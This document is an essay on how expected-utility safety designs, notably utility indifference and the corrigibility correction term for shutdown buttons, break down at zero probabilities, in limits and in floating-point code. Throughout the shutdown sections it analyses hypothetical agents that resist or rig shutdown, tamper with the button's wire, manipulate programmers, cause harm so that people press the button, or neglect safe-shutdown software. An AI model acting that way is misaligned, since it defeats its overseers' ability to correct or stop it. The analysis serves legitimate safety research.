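# Where expected-utility safety designs break down at zero probabilities and in the limit

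## Conditioning on events of probability zero, and the repairs known before 2000

Expected utility is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome of an action a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is. The action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind. AI safety researchers use it to model capable machines, and many of their proposals for controlling such machines change how expected utility is calculated. One design, for instance, adjusts the utility so that the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button.

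Such changes often introduce a conditional expectation, which is the average of a quantity over only the cases in which a given event happens. Calculating it requires dividing by the probability of that event. If the agent is certain that the event will not happen, that probability is zero and the formula is undefined. The formula does have a value when the agent is almost certain, but perhaps not one its designers would have wanted. Probability theorists knew about the problem of dividing by zero long before anyone used conditional expectations in a safety proposal, and by the end of the 1990s philosophers and game theorists had worked out several repairs.

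### Expected utility and the ratio formula

Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, gives the two textbook versions of the sum. Leonard Savage's version, from 1954, assumes that the world is in one of several states S which the agent's choice does not affect. The value of an action A is then

V(A) = Σ P(S) · V(A and S),

with one term for each state. Suppose that rain has probability 0.3, that carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and that going without is worth 10 if it stays dry and −10 if it rains. Going without has the value 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 10 = 4, so the agent takes the umbrella.

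Richard Jeffrey worried in 1965 that an agent cannot always find states that its actions do not affect. He replaced P(S), the probability of a state, with P(S given A), its probability given that the agent takes action A. This requires a conditional probability for every available action, including those the agent is sure it will not take.

The usual way to compute a conditional probability is the ratio formula,

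P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The expected utility given an event B is calculated the same way, by adding up probability times utility over the outcomes in B and dividing by P(B). Andrei Kolmogorov included this ratio in his 1933 axioms, which still define probability theory, on the condition that P(B) is greater than zero.

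The proviso is needed because if B has probability zero, so does "A and B", and the ratio is 0/0. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, shows the problem by writing the formula as a product, P(A and B) = P(A given B) · P(B). When P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(A given B), so the equation does not determine that value.

The problem has a counterpart in choice. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) determine what an agent prefers given an event by comparing two plans that differ only in what happens if the event occurs. If the event has probability zero, the difference adds nothing to either plan's expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between all such plans, even between a good one and a disastrous one. In their review of the standard theory, they state that an event has probability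 zero if and only if the agent is indifferent in this way. So an expected-utility maximiser that is certain nobody will press a button has no reason of its own to prefer one plan over another for the case in which somebody does.

### Impossible events, events of measure zero, and limits

An impossible event, such as a die showing a number that is both odd and even, has probability zero, and nobody needs to know what would follow if it happened. But some events that can happen also have probability zero. Suppose an infinitely fine dart lands somewhere in the interval from 0 to 1, with every region as likely as any other of the same width. Its chance of landing in a region of width 0.01 is 0.01, and its chance of landing exactly on 1/4, a point with no width, is zero. Wherever the dart lands, that point had probability zero beforehand. A fair coin landing heads on every toss forever also has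 probability zero. Mathematicians say that such events have measure zero.

Assigning the probabilities more carefully cannot avoid these zeros, as *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) shows with a short proof. For any positive whole number n, at most n mutually exclusive events can have probability 1/n or more, so only countably many can have positive probability. An interval has uncountably many points, so any assignment of real-number probabilities leaves uncountably many of them with probability zero or no probability.

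Certainty is a different source of zeros, and it matters more for machines because they choose among finitely many options. It produces zeros in even the smallest finite problem. In Hájek's example, an agent sees a die land odd and updates on that observation. It now assigns probability zero to "even", although the die could have landed even. An agent that knows its own decision rule may be just as certain that it will not take some action, and that certainty alone gives the action probability zero.

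A different approach is to take a limit over a sequence of events, each with positive probability, that shrinks towards an event of probability zero. The ratio formula gives a value at every step, and these values may converge. The limit depends on the sequence, so two sequences that shrink towards the same event can give different limits.

### Four ways for a design to fail

The most obvious failure occurs when the agent's formula conditions on an event to which the agent gives probability zero, which leaves the formula undefined. The agent's behavior then depends on details that its designers probably never considered part of the safety argument.

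The conditional expectation given an event B is defined whenever B has positive probability p, however small. Suppose that, within B, utilities of 10 and 0 are equally likely. The conditional expectation is then 5 whether p is one half or one in a trillion, because dividing by p cancels p. An agent that maximises this quantity treats B as certain and will give up anything outside B for a slight gain inside it. This can be a problem, although some designers want it. The conditional expectation stays at 5 for every positive p but is undefined when p is zero.

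Without the division by p, the probability of B, the formula has the opposite problem, because the agent's incentive shrinks to zero along with p. A reward of 100 that arrives only when B happens contributes 100p to the agent's total. At a probability of one in a million that is 0.0001, and any other consideration worth more than 0.0001 outweighs it. The formula is still defined at p = 0, but the agent has no incentive there.

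Other designs come with a theorem that guarantees the desired behaviour only in the limit, as some small probability goes to zero or as the agent's experience grows without end. A real agent acts before the limit, and how much this matters depends on how fast its behaviour converges. Suppose an agent does something unsafe with probability 1/n on its nth day. That probability goes to zero, but the expected number of unsafe acts is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound and passes 14 within a million days.

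### How software can hide an undefined value

A calculation on paper stops at 0/0, but on most computers it continues. Nearly all processors follow IEEE 754, the standard for arithmetic with fractional numbers, under which 0/0 produces a special value called "not a number", or NaN. The GNU manual for the C language distinguishes a signalling NaN, which can interrupt a program, from a quiet one, which does not, and 0/0 produces a quiet NaN. The processor records the event in a status flag, but a program can detect it that way only if its code checks the flag.

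According to GNU's *Infinity and NaN*, nearly every calculation that contains a NaN produces another NaN, and NaN is not equal to, greater than or less than anything, including itself. Any test of whether one value is larger than another therefore returns false if either value is NaN.

The most common way to pick the best action is to take the first action on a list as the best so far, go through the rest, and switch whenever a larger value turns up. Checking whether one value is larger than another returns "false" if either is NaN, so the choice can depend on the order of the list. If the values are 3, NaN and 7, the program passes over NaN and chooses the action worth 7. If the order is NaN, 3, 7, neither 3 nor 7 counts as larger than NaN, so the program chooses the action with the undefined value. Both cases are silent failures, because the agent still acts and nothing signals that the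 safety term has stopped working.

Programmers run into this regularly. Belopolsky (2011), in *Issue11986*, reported that Python's `min` function, given NaN and 5, returned NaN when NaN came first and 5 when it came second. Python's developers closed the report as "not a bug", saying that the function's result is not guaranteed for values without a complete ordering. GHC's *min / max do not always return the other argument*, a bug report for the main Haskell compiler, documents the same dependence on order, with a NaN that the user made by typing 0/0.

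Other tools give stable answers, but the answers differ between tools. NumPy, the usual library for numerical work in Python, has two functions for finding the position of the largest entry. One picks out the NaN in its documented example, and the other skips it. Chen (2017), in *The Removal/Demotion of MinNum and MaxNum Operations from IEEE 754™-2018*, surveyed programming languages and chips for the working group behind the standard. The maximum of 1 and a quiet NaN is 1 in C, which treats the NaN as missing data, and NaN in Java. The working group dropped or downgraded the standard's minimum and maximum operations because their results could change with the grouping of the numbers. Chen's survey includes an instruction on ARM chips that returns 2 as the maximum of 1, 2, 3 and a signalling NaN, because it compares the numbers in pairs and loses the 3 along with the NaN it was paired with.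 Signalling NaNs are the rarer kind, and the instruction does raise a flag, but the example shows that a single bad entry can make a program lose its best legitimate option.

The danger depends on the software. Plain Python departs from the floating-point standard and stops with an error on 0.0/0.0, which is much better behaviour for a safety term. A positive probability can also become zero during the computation. When a product of small numbers is too small for the machine to represent, it underflows, losing precision gradually and eventually becoming zero. The common 64-bit format cannot hold a number as small as 10 to the power −400, which is the probability of a sequence of 200 independent steps with a chance of 1 in 100 each. Careful programmers store logarithms of probabilities for this reason. Without that precaution, a design that is sound on paper because all its probabilities are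 positive can still end up dividing zero by zero.

### Is there a right answer to find?

A programmer who catches the NaN has to replace it with some number. People have long disputed whether there is a correct number, and the best-known case is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. In it, a point is chosen at random on a sphere, with equal areas equally likely. The problem is to find the probability that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole, given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles.

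Half the length of that circle is closer to the equator than to a pole, which suggests 1/2. But Myrvold points out that the fraction of the sphere's surface closer to the equator is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Every point lies on some circle of this kind, and the circles are all alike, so each should give 0.707 if their average is to match the figure for the whole sphere. The two answers come from different ways of approximating the circle. A band of constant width around it gives 1/2 as the band narrows. A wedge between two neighbouring meridians, which is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, gives 0.707. The circle itself has no area and doesn't determine which approximation to use.

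Hájek thinks that in many cases there is a right answer and the ratio formula is wrong because it fails to give it. He argues that conditional probability is an everyday concept, older than the formula, so the formula can be wrong about it. Surely the probability of any possible event, given that very event, is 1, and the chance that the dart landed on 1/4, given that it landed on 1/4 or 3/4, is one half. The formula gives no value for either when the event conditioned on has probability zero. He also gives examples that don't involve probability zero. The chance that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it, is one half even if nobody has a probability for Joe's tossing it, and some philosophers hold that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own free choices. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion, and that the ratio formula is a constraint on it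 that applies when the unconditional probabilities exist and P(B) is positive.

One defense of the formula is that a rational agent never gives probability zero to anything possible. Hájek answers that learning by conditioning produces such zeros, as with the die that landed odd, so this defense implies that ordinary learning is irrational. A second defense uses infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the dart has the same infinitesimal chance ε of hitting 1/4 as of hitting 3/4, the probability that it hit 1/4, given that it hit one of the two, is ε/2ε, or one half. Hájek objects that nobody can say which infinitesimal ε is, because the proofs that suitable number systems exist don't single one out. He also objects that Kolmogorov's rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities makes no sense for such numbers.

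Kolmogorov's own reply was to define probability conditional on the outcome of a whole experiment, such as finding out which meridian the point lies on, and to require these conditional probabilities to average out to the known unconditional ones. Hájek accepts that this recovers one half in his examples, though he thinks it fails where the unconditional probabilities are vague or missing. But on the sphere, the answer for one circle depends on which family of circles the experiment could have revealed. A single circle also contributes nothing to the average, so one could change the answer for that circle alone and still meet the requirement.

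Myrvold makes the strongest case for leaving these quantities undefined. Let Y be the square root of the number X that the dart hits. "X is 1/4 or 3/4" and "Y is 1/2 or √3/2" describe the same event. But Y is more likely to fall near the top of the interval, so small windows of equal width around its two values give the lower one a share of about 0.37, where the same method applied to X gave one half. Myrvold thinks the answer of one half comes from a symmetry that people add to the problem without noticing, and that they should state it openly as a stipulation. Some stipulations also conflict. If a point is known to be on the equator at a longitude that is a rational number of degrees, its probabilities cannot both stay the same under every rotation by a rational angle and obey Kolmogorov's rule for infinite sums. Statisticians use quantities that look like probabilities given a measure-zero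 event, and Myrvold treats these as auxiliary functions for calculating other probabilities.

Hájek and Myrvold are closer than they look on the point that matters most for design: if a probability conditional on a zero-probability event has a value, that value comes from information that the unconditional probabilities leave out. Pruss (2011) describes two random processes with the same unconditional probabilities, the second of which cannot produce the number 1/2. Given that the result is 1/2 or 3/4, the chance of 1/2 is intuitively one half for the first process and zero for the second. No rule that uses only the unconditional probabilities can give both answers. Pruss takes this to confirm Hájek's conclusion, but it fits Myrvold's equally well. They disagree about whether to supply the missing information or leave the value undefined. A philosopher can leave it undefined, but an agent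 whose decision rule contains that term needs a value unless its designers ensure that the agent never has to condition on such an event.

### The repairs, on one example

Suppose an agent considers three outcomes, a, b and c, and is certain of a, so b and c both have probability zero. Outcome b has utility 10 and outcome c has utility 0. The ratio formula gives the expected utility conditional on "b or c" as (0 · 10 + 0 · 0)/0, which is undefined.

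Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, among others, made conditional probability basic, as Hájek recommends. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, states the axioms, which are essentially Rényi's of 1955. The theory begins with a list of events on which one may condition, and the list may include events of probability zero. For each event U on it:

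- the probability of U given U is 1;
- if V and W cannot both happen, the probability of "V or W" given U is the sum of their separate probabilities given U;
- if V is part of X and X is part of U, the probability of V given U equals the probability of V given X times the probability of X given U.

A Popper space places two further requirements on the list of events one may condition on. If the list includes an event, it also includes any event that contains it, and any part of it that has positive probability given that event.

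In the example, let q be the probability of b given "b or c". The third axiom requires the probability of b to equal q times the probability of "b or c". Both probabilities are 0, so this becomes 0 = q · 0, which holds for any q from 0 to 1. The expected utility given "b or c" is 10q, so it can be anything from 0 to 10. The axioms allow q to be defined and ensure that it is consistent with the other conditional probabilities, but someone still has to choose its value.

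Blume and colleagues proposed lexicographic beliefs, named after dictionary order. The agent has several probability distributions, ranked by priority. To compare two actions, it computes their expected utilities under the first distribution. It uses the second only if those are exactly equal, the third only if the second also gives a tie, and so on. They illustrate this with a die. The first distribution gives each face probability 1/6, the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12, and the third gives each of the eight corners 1/8. The agent treats landing on an edge as infinitely less likely than landing on a face, but the possibility can still decide between actions that tie under the first distribution.

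Conditioning on an event means discarding every distribution that gives the event probability zero and applying the ratio formula to the ones that remain. Given that the die came to rest on an edge or a corner, the agent drops the distribution over faces and believes the die is on an edge. In the three-outcome example, the first distribution puts all its probability on a. The leading expected utility given "b or c" is 10 if the second distribution puts all its probability on b and the third puts all its probability on c, but 5 if the second splits its probability evenly between b and c.

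The paper's betting example shows a drawback of this repair. One bet pays v dollars if the die shows a one. Another pays a dollar if it shows a two or lands on any edge. At v = 1 the bets tie on the faces, so the agent takes the second because it also pays on the edges. If v is above 1, even by a millionth of a cent, the agent takes the first bet and the edges don't affect the choice. A safety consideration in the second distribution would likewise decide only exact ties, which are rare when utilities vary continuously. The repair gives the agent sensible beliefs after an unexpected event, but almost no incentive to prepare for one.

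Game theorists needed a repair because the outcome of a game can depend on moves that nobody makes. A player often avoids a move because of how an opponent would respond, and the opponent's best response depends on what it would believe after a move it was sure would not come. In 1975, Reinhard Selten introduced trembles, which give every option a small positive probability. The distribution over moves then has full support, so the ratio formula applies everywhere. One solves the game with the trembles in place and then lets them shrink to zero. David Kreps and Robert Wilson used the same device in 1982 to define beliefs at points that play never reaches. They accepted a belief there only if it was a limit of beliefs that the ratio formula gives when every move has positive probability. Trembles are closely related to lexicographic beliefs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in the companion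 paper *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, characterised Selten's equilibria in lexicographic terms, and Halpern describes a pair of ordered distributions, roughly, as the first plus an infinitesimal times the second.

Trembles give b and c small positive probabilities, so we can compute the expected utility given "b or c" with the ratio formula. If b has probability ε and c has probability ε², the expected utility is 10ε/(ε + ε²) = 10/(1 + ε).

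| Probability of b | Probability of c | Value at ε = 0.01 | Value as ε goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 9.90 | 10 |
| ε | ε | 5 | 5 |
| ε² | ε | 0.10 | 0 |

In all three rows, the beliefs converge to the original ones, in which a is certain. Other ratios between the trembles give every value in between; with b three times as likely as c, the value is 7.5. If the agent were offered a sure 6 in place of whatever "b or c" brings, it would refuse in the first row and accept in the other two. Its decision depends entirely on the ratio of two probabilities that the modeller introduced and then took to zero, so a repair of this kind adds an assumption that the original probabilities do not contain.

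Sometimes there are grounds for the assumption. If b takes one mistake and c takes two independent ones, probabilities of ε and ε² are natural and the answer is 10. But if one fault can cause both mistakes together, and does so about as often as the single mistake occurs, then c also has a probability of about ε and the answer is 5. Independence is also harder to define at this scale. Blume and colleagues show that three definitions of it that agree for ordinary probabilities no longer agree once infinitesimal ones are allowed. Trembles can also be real, as when a learning agent occasionally picks an action at random to explore. The relative probabilities then depend on how the agent works, and its designers can set and measure them, but the agent sometimes takes the action it considers worse.

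## Utility indifference and the shutdown button, 2010 to 2015

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing that reason by adjusting the agent's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not a chosen event, such as a shutdown, occurs.

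Armstrong imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI would stop the person or disable the detonator before doing anything suspicious. But if the AI valued being destroyed exactly as much as succeeding, doing so would gain it nothing and would give its plan more chances to go wrong. The designers can't set the two values equal by hand, because they would need to know how much the AI values turning against people, and if they knew that, they would lower it. They need a method that makes the values equal even when nobody fully understands the AI's utility function.

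### Armstrong's adjusted utility

Let X be a random event with two outcomes. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and if X = 0 they do not. Armstrong sorts the possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the moment of X. Within a group E, the worlds with X = 1 form the set E1 and the worlds with X = 0 form the set E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the expected utilities given each set. The agent keeps its original utility u in E0, but in E1 it has the new utility

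v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose E1 contains two equally likely worlds with utilities 1 and 3, and E0 has an expected utility of 10. Then U(E1) is 2, and the new utilities in E1 are 1 − 2 + 10 = 9 and 3 − 2 + 10 = 11. Their average is 10, the same as E0's expected utility, and the agent still prefers the better world by the same margin of 2.

The proof of indifference relies on U(E1) and U(E0) being constants within a group. The expected value of v given E1 is therefore U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0). The expected value of v given E0 is also U(E0), so moving probability between the two sets does not change the expected value of v. Armstrong argues that evidence arriving before X cannot remove this indifference, because worlds with the same history look identical until X happens. An observation that rules out one world in a group therefore rules out the whole group.

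That last step fails if the agent can work out the result of X in advance. An agent that learns that X = 0 is impossible rules out E0, but it still needs U(E0) to value the worlds in E1, and the ratio formula now gives zero divided by zero. Armstrong warned that this "may lead to errors, depending on the implementation", so he preferred a quantum measurement for X. A capable agent might be able to predict an ordinary coin toss by measuring the force and angle of the throw. On the standard view of quantum physics, nothing that happens before a measurement determines its result, so the agent cannot become certain of it in advance. Armstrong's fallback was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

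A quantum event also keeps the probability of X = 1 the same in every history. Armstrong uses this to show that the agent can apply his formula to large bundles of groups and refine them later without invalidating its earlier calculations. The result needs the constant probability, because otherwise an agent can be indifferent to X within each history but not across all of them. Suppose two histories are equally likely, one worth 0 and the other worth 10, whatever the value of X. If X = 1 has probability 0.9 after the bad history and 0.1 after the good one, worlds with X = 1 are worth 1 on average and worlds with X = 0 are worth 9. A similar correlation between the event and the value of the history caused a problem for the shutdown design of 2015.

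Armstrong calls the whole adjustment a filter. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. He hoped that an AI rewriting its own utility function would move from one filtered utility to another, but he did not think this was guaranteed. For instance, the AI might raise the utility of turning against people in worlds where X never happens, which the filter does not affect.

A designer could get much the same behaviour by making the AI certain that nobody will ever press its off button. Armstrong (2015) rejected this in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* because such a belief is hard to define and because false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. The post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* adds that the AI might deduce that people had tampered with its beliefs and change them back.

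Armstrong changed the agent's values instead, and chose an easily defined event. The off button sends a signal along a wire. A random event on the wire nearly always lets the signal through but occasionally blocks it, and the agent values both results equally. The designers can make a block as unlikely as they like. In a footnote, Armstrong says that they could set its probability to zero, but that this might interfere with the AI's computation of counterfactuals. A probability of zero would again produce zero divided by zero in his formula.

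The adjustment revalues only the worlds in which the signal gets through, giving them the value of worlds in which the wire blocks it. The agent therefore acts as if the signal never gets through, even though its beliefs stay accurate.

### A model with three steps and five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to a small model. (The colleagues were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong himself.) They want an agent to be corrigible, meaning that it does not resist, and ideally helps, attempts to correct it or shut it down. In the model, the agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally it takes a second action, a2. The programmers supply a normal utility UN, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility US, which rewards shutting down. The combined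 utility has to meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises UN.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use UN if no one presses the button and US if someone does. Whether this works depends on how much a completed shutdown is worth. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of UN, the agent can lower that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9.

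| Value of a completed shutdown | Leave the button alone | Pay to make a press unlikely | Pay to make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth only 2, the agent accepts a loss to prevent a press. If it is worth 20, the agent accepts a loss to cause one. Soares and colleagues prove that the first failure occurs whenever the value is low enough, and the second whenever it is high enough. An agent that wants the button pressed but cannot reach it might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. At 10, the middle row, the agent leaves the button alone, but the programmers would have to know that figure beforehand, and it would have to stay right. If the agent later won a lottery, for example, it would again gain more from staying on.

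### The correction term

To keep the two cases equal, Soares and colleagues use a correction term, an amount added to the utility after a press that depends on the agent's first action. The combined utility is UN if there is no press and US + f(a1) if there is one, where

f(a1) = E[UN given no press] − E[US given press].

Both expectations assume the agent has taken a1. The first adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from US.

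The term f(a1) is the same for every second action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. After a press, the agent therefore maximises US and shuts down. This keeps the definition from being circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on a utility that includes f.

Before it knows whether there will be a press, the agent's expected utility for a1 is

P(no press) · E[UN given no press] + P(press) · (E[US given press] + f(a1)).

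When f(a1) is written out, the two US terms cancel and the bracket reduces to E[UN given no press]. Both cases now have the same expected value, and their probabilities add up to 1. So the whole sum equals

E[UN given no press].

The agent picks the first action, a1, that maximises this quantity, and it will not give up any of it to change the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues state in their fifth theorem that the agent chooses a1 exactly like a UN-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button.

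The correction term divides by the probability of a press and by the probability of no press, and the definition doesn't cover the case where either is zero. If a1 rules out a press, E[US given press] is undefined. On paper this doesn't matter, because the term applies only when there is a press. But a program that adds up every case gets NaN, which leaves the action with no usable value. If a1 makes a press certain, E[UN given no press] is undefined, and this matters even on paper because the term does apply. Koen Holtman later met an undefined correction term in a simulated agent.

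### A coin, an arm and a lottery

Soares and colleagues also found a failure that can occur without zero probabilities. Their agent gets 10 units of UN if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. If it watches, E[UN given no press] is 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[UN given no press] is 1 · 10 + 0 · 0 = 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm.

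The arm has no effect on the coin. Half the time the coin lands tails and the agent shuts down, but the correction term then credits it with the 10 units it would have expected if the button had not been pressed. The agent arranges its own shutdown in the bad cases, which violates the third requirement.

A lottery makes the effect much larger. Suppose a ticket wins a jackpot J with probability w, and the arm presses the button unless the ticket wins. Without the arm, the ticket is worth wJ. With it, the only cases without a press are wins, and the ratio formula gives

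E[UN given no press] = (w · J) / w = J.

The probability of winning cancels out. A ticket with one chance in 100 million of winning 1 million is worth 0.01 on its own and 1 million with the arm. The agent would therefore turn down a safe project worth 900,000 for a plan that almost certainly ends in its shutdown with nothing gained. Researchers have called such a device an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels, because the agent acts as if the arm could make unlikely events happen.

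The formula values the plan at J for every w above zero, however small. If the ticket is a fake and w is zero, the formula gives 0/0, so the plan's value is undefined. Using the limit as w shrinks to zero would set that value to J, although a fake ticket is worthless. Underflow can also make a program compute 0/0 when w is positive but extremely small.

If the arm is instead unreliable, and fails to press with probability d after a losing ticket, some of the cases without a press are losses, and the plan is worth wJ / (w + (1 − w)d). At w = 0 this is zero, as it should be, so the chance of failure acts as a tremble. But the tremble only protects against the trick if failures are much more common than wins. With one chance in 100 million of winning, a failure rate of one in a million cuts the plan's value to about 1% of J, while a rate of one in 10 billion leaves 99%, so the agent has an incentive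 to build a more reliable arm.

Conversely, if an arm already presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent has an incentive to remove the arm. Soares and colleagues point out that people can fill the same role as the arm. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down after something it counts as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that someone presses the button.

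This behaviour can also arise without the correction term. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an agent that gives a fixed weight of 0.75 to UN given no press and 0.25 to US given a press, whatever the real probability of a press. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then acts as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%.

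Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the weight on a press to match its real probability under the action the agent chooses. Arbital uses the asteroid to explain why a simple version of this probably fails. If the weight starts at 0.1, the agent commits to pressing if the asteroid hits. A press then has a 99% chance, so the weight has to rise to 0.99. At that weight, the agent does better by pressing only if the asteroid misses, which lowers the chance of a press to 1%, and the calculation never settles.

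### No price for keeping the shutdown behaviour

The correction term also fails the fourth requirement. In their sixth theorem, Soares and colleagues compare two first actions, one better by ε in E[UN given no press] and the other better by δ in E[US given press]. The agent takes the one with the higher E[UN given no press], however small ε and however large δ.

Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and it takes a little more work to make the machines stop safely after someone presses the shutdown button. The careful software has a UN of 99 and a US of 0. The careless version has a UN of 100 and a US of −1,000,000. If someone presses the button, the correction term for the careless version is 100 + 1,000,000, which brings the agent's utility to 100. With the careful version, it would be 99. Because the correction cancels the entire penalty for the damage,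 the agent writes the careless software.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares the agent to a gambler dividing $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss decides which box the gambler gets, but the casino will top up the blue box to match the red one, so the gambler puts everything in the red box. Money in the blue box stands for the effort the agent spends on shutting down safely.

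Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. An agent that acts repeatedly has to recalculate the correction. If its plans ignore the recalculation, it will disapprove of what its later selves do. If its plans take the recalculation into account, any damage to its shutdown behaviour brings a matching increase in the correction.

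Armstrong accepted in 2015 that his agent would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain now, and wrote that indifference requires this. Soares and colleagues saw that their own requirements conflicted, because an agent that behaves exactly like a UN-maximiser until someone presses the button cannot also give up UN to keep the button useful. Telling it to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what would not work either, since it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

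### A random event the agent cannot influence

Soares and colleagues condition on the press itself, which the agent can influence. Armstrong's version relies on a random event on the wire, and this defeats the lottery trick. Let s = 1 mean that someone presses the button and x = 1 that the signal gets through. The agent switches to US only if both are 1, and keeps UN in every other case. After a switch, its utility is

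US − E[US given s = 1 and x = 1] + E[UN given s = 1 and x = 0].

The US terms cancel in expectation, as before. The expected utility of the first action is therefore

P(s = 0) · E[UN given s = 0] + P(s = 1) · E[UN given s = 1 and x = 0].

This sum weights a press by its real probability, but the agent values the press as if the wire had blocked the signal. Suppose the arm presses the button if the ticket loses. The agent wins J with probability w. With probability 1 − w it gets nothing, because a losing ticket is worthless even if the signal is blocked. The total is wJ, the same as without the arm, and it is zero when w = 0.

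This works only if x is unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions do not affect its probability. An agent that could tamper with the wire would ensure that the button is pressed and block the signal only if the ticket wins. The condition "s = 1 and x = 0" would then guarantee a win, and the plan would again be worth J.

Soares and colleagues note that even when x is independent, Armstrong's version makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Suppose the wire blocks the signal with probability 10^−100. The agent has assets worth 1, and a businessperson has assets worth 10. The agent promises to press its own button and offers a bet in which it hands over everything it owns if the signal gets through, and the businessperson does the same if the wire blocks it. The businessperson accepts because the profit looks almost certain.

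Since the agent is going to press the button, s = 1 is certain and only E[UN given s = 1 and x = 0] counts. In that case the agent wins the bet and has assets worth 11, instead of the 1 it would have without betting. It therefore bets, although it knows it will lose everything with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The correction term credits it with the winnings from the blocked case even when the signal gets through. Without a press, the agent would weigh the bet at its true odds and refuse, so the bet also gives it a reason to press its own button.

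The formula still conditions on s = 1, which has probability zero if the agent makes a press impossible. Armstrong's 2010 version avoids this by comparing worlds within a single history. If a history has positive probability, both results of a genuinely random X have positive probability after it. A program can still lose this protection through rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes exactly 1, so code that computes the chance of a block as 1 minus the chance of success gets zero.

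### Replacing the condition with an intervention

Soares and colleagues compared the agent with the arm to one that follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and an early reply replaced "given no press" with do(no press), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation.

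Conditioning on no press keeps only the cases in which the button is not pressed. An intervention keeps every case, sets the button to "not pressed" in each, and recalculates whatever the button affects. The causes of a press stay as they were but no longer affect the button, so if the coin lands tails, the arm still pushes but the button stays up. The coin remains fair because the button does not affect it, so E[UN given do(no press)] is 5 with or without the arm. The lottery plan is worth wJ for every w, including zero.

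The value is defined even when the agent is certain that the button will be pressed. The ratio formula removes the cases with a press, then divides by the probability of no press to rescale the rest. An intervention removes no cases, so it needs no rescaling.

But it requires a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and the direct causes of each. The model also needs a rule for how each variable responds to every combination of its causes, including combinations that never occur. For example, one rule has to cover what happens when the arm pushes and the button does not move. These rules supply the information that, according to both Hájek and Myrvold, the unconditional probabilities leave out. If a rule for a case that never occurs is wrong, the agent will never observe anything that corrects it.

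Where the intervention enters the utility also matters. One early formula gave the agent UN + E[US given do(press)] if there was no press, and US + E[UN given do(no press)] if there was one. If the shutdown part is worth the same amount k throughout, watching the coin is worth 5 + k. With the arm, heads brings 10 + k and tails brings 5 + k, for an average of 7.5 + k, so the agent still builds the arm. The incentive also remains in the lottery, although the arm can now add at most another wJ to the ticket's value.

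The agent has no such incentive if it chooses its first action entirely by the results of interventions. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes an agent that maximises

q · E[UN given do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[US given do(press)],

where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This agent will pay to keep its shutdown behaviour. At q = 1/2, it gives up 1 unit of UN whenever that gains more than 1 unit of US. As q approaches 1 the agent becomes indifferent in much the same way as Armstrong's.

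The post also shows how a rare random event could replace the intervention. A hidden mechanism holds the button up with a small probability ε, another pushes it down with the same probability, and otherwise the button works normally. The agent counts UN only in the first case and US only in the second. Since ε multiplies the agent's entire expected utility, the ranking of its actions is the same for every positive ε. At ε = 0, every action has zero expected utility, so the agent has no incentive to do anything.

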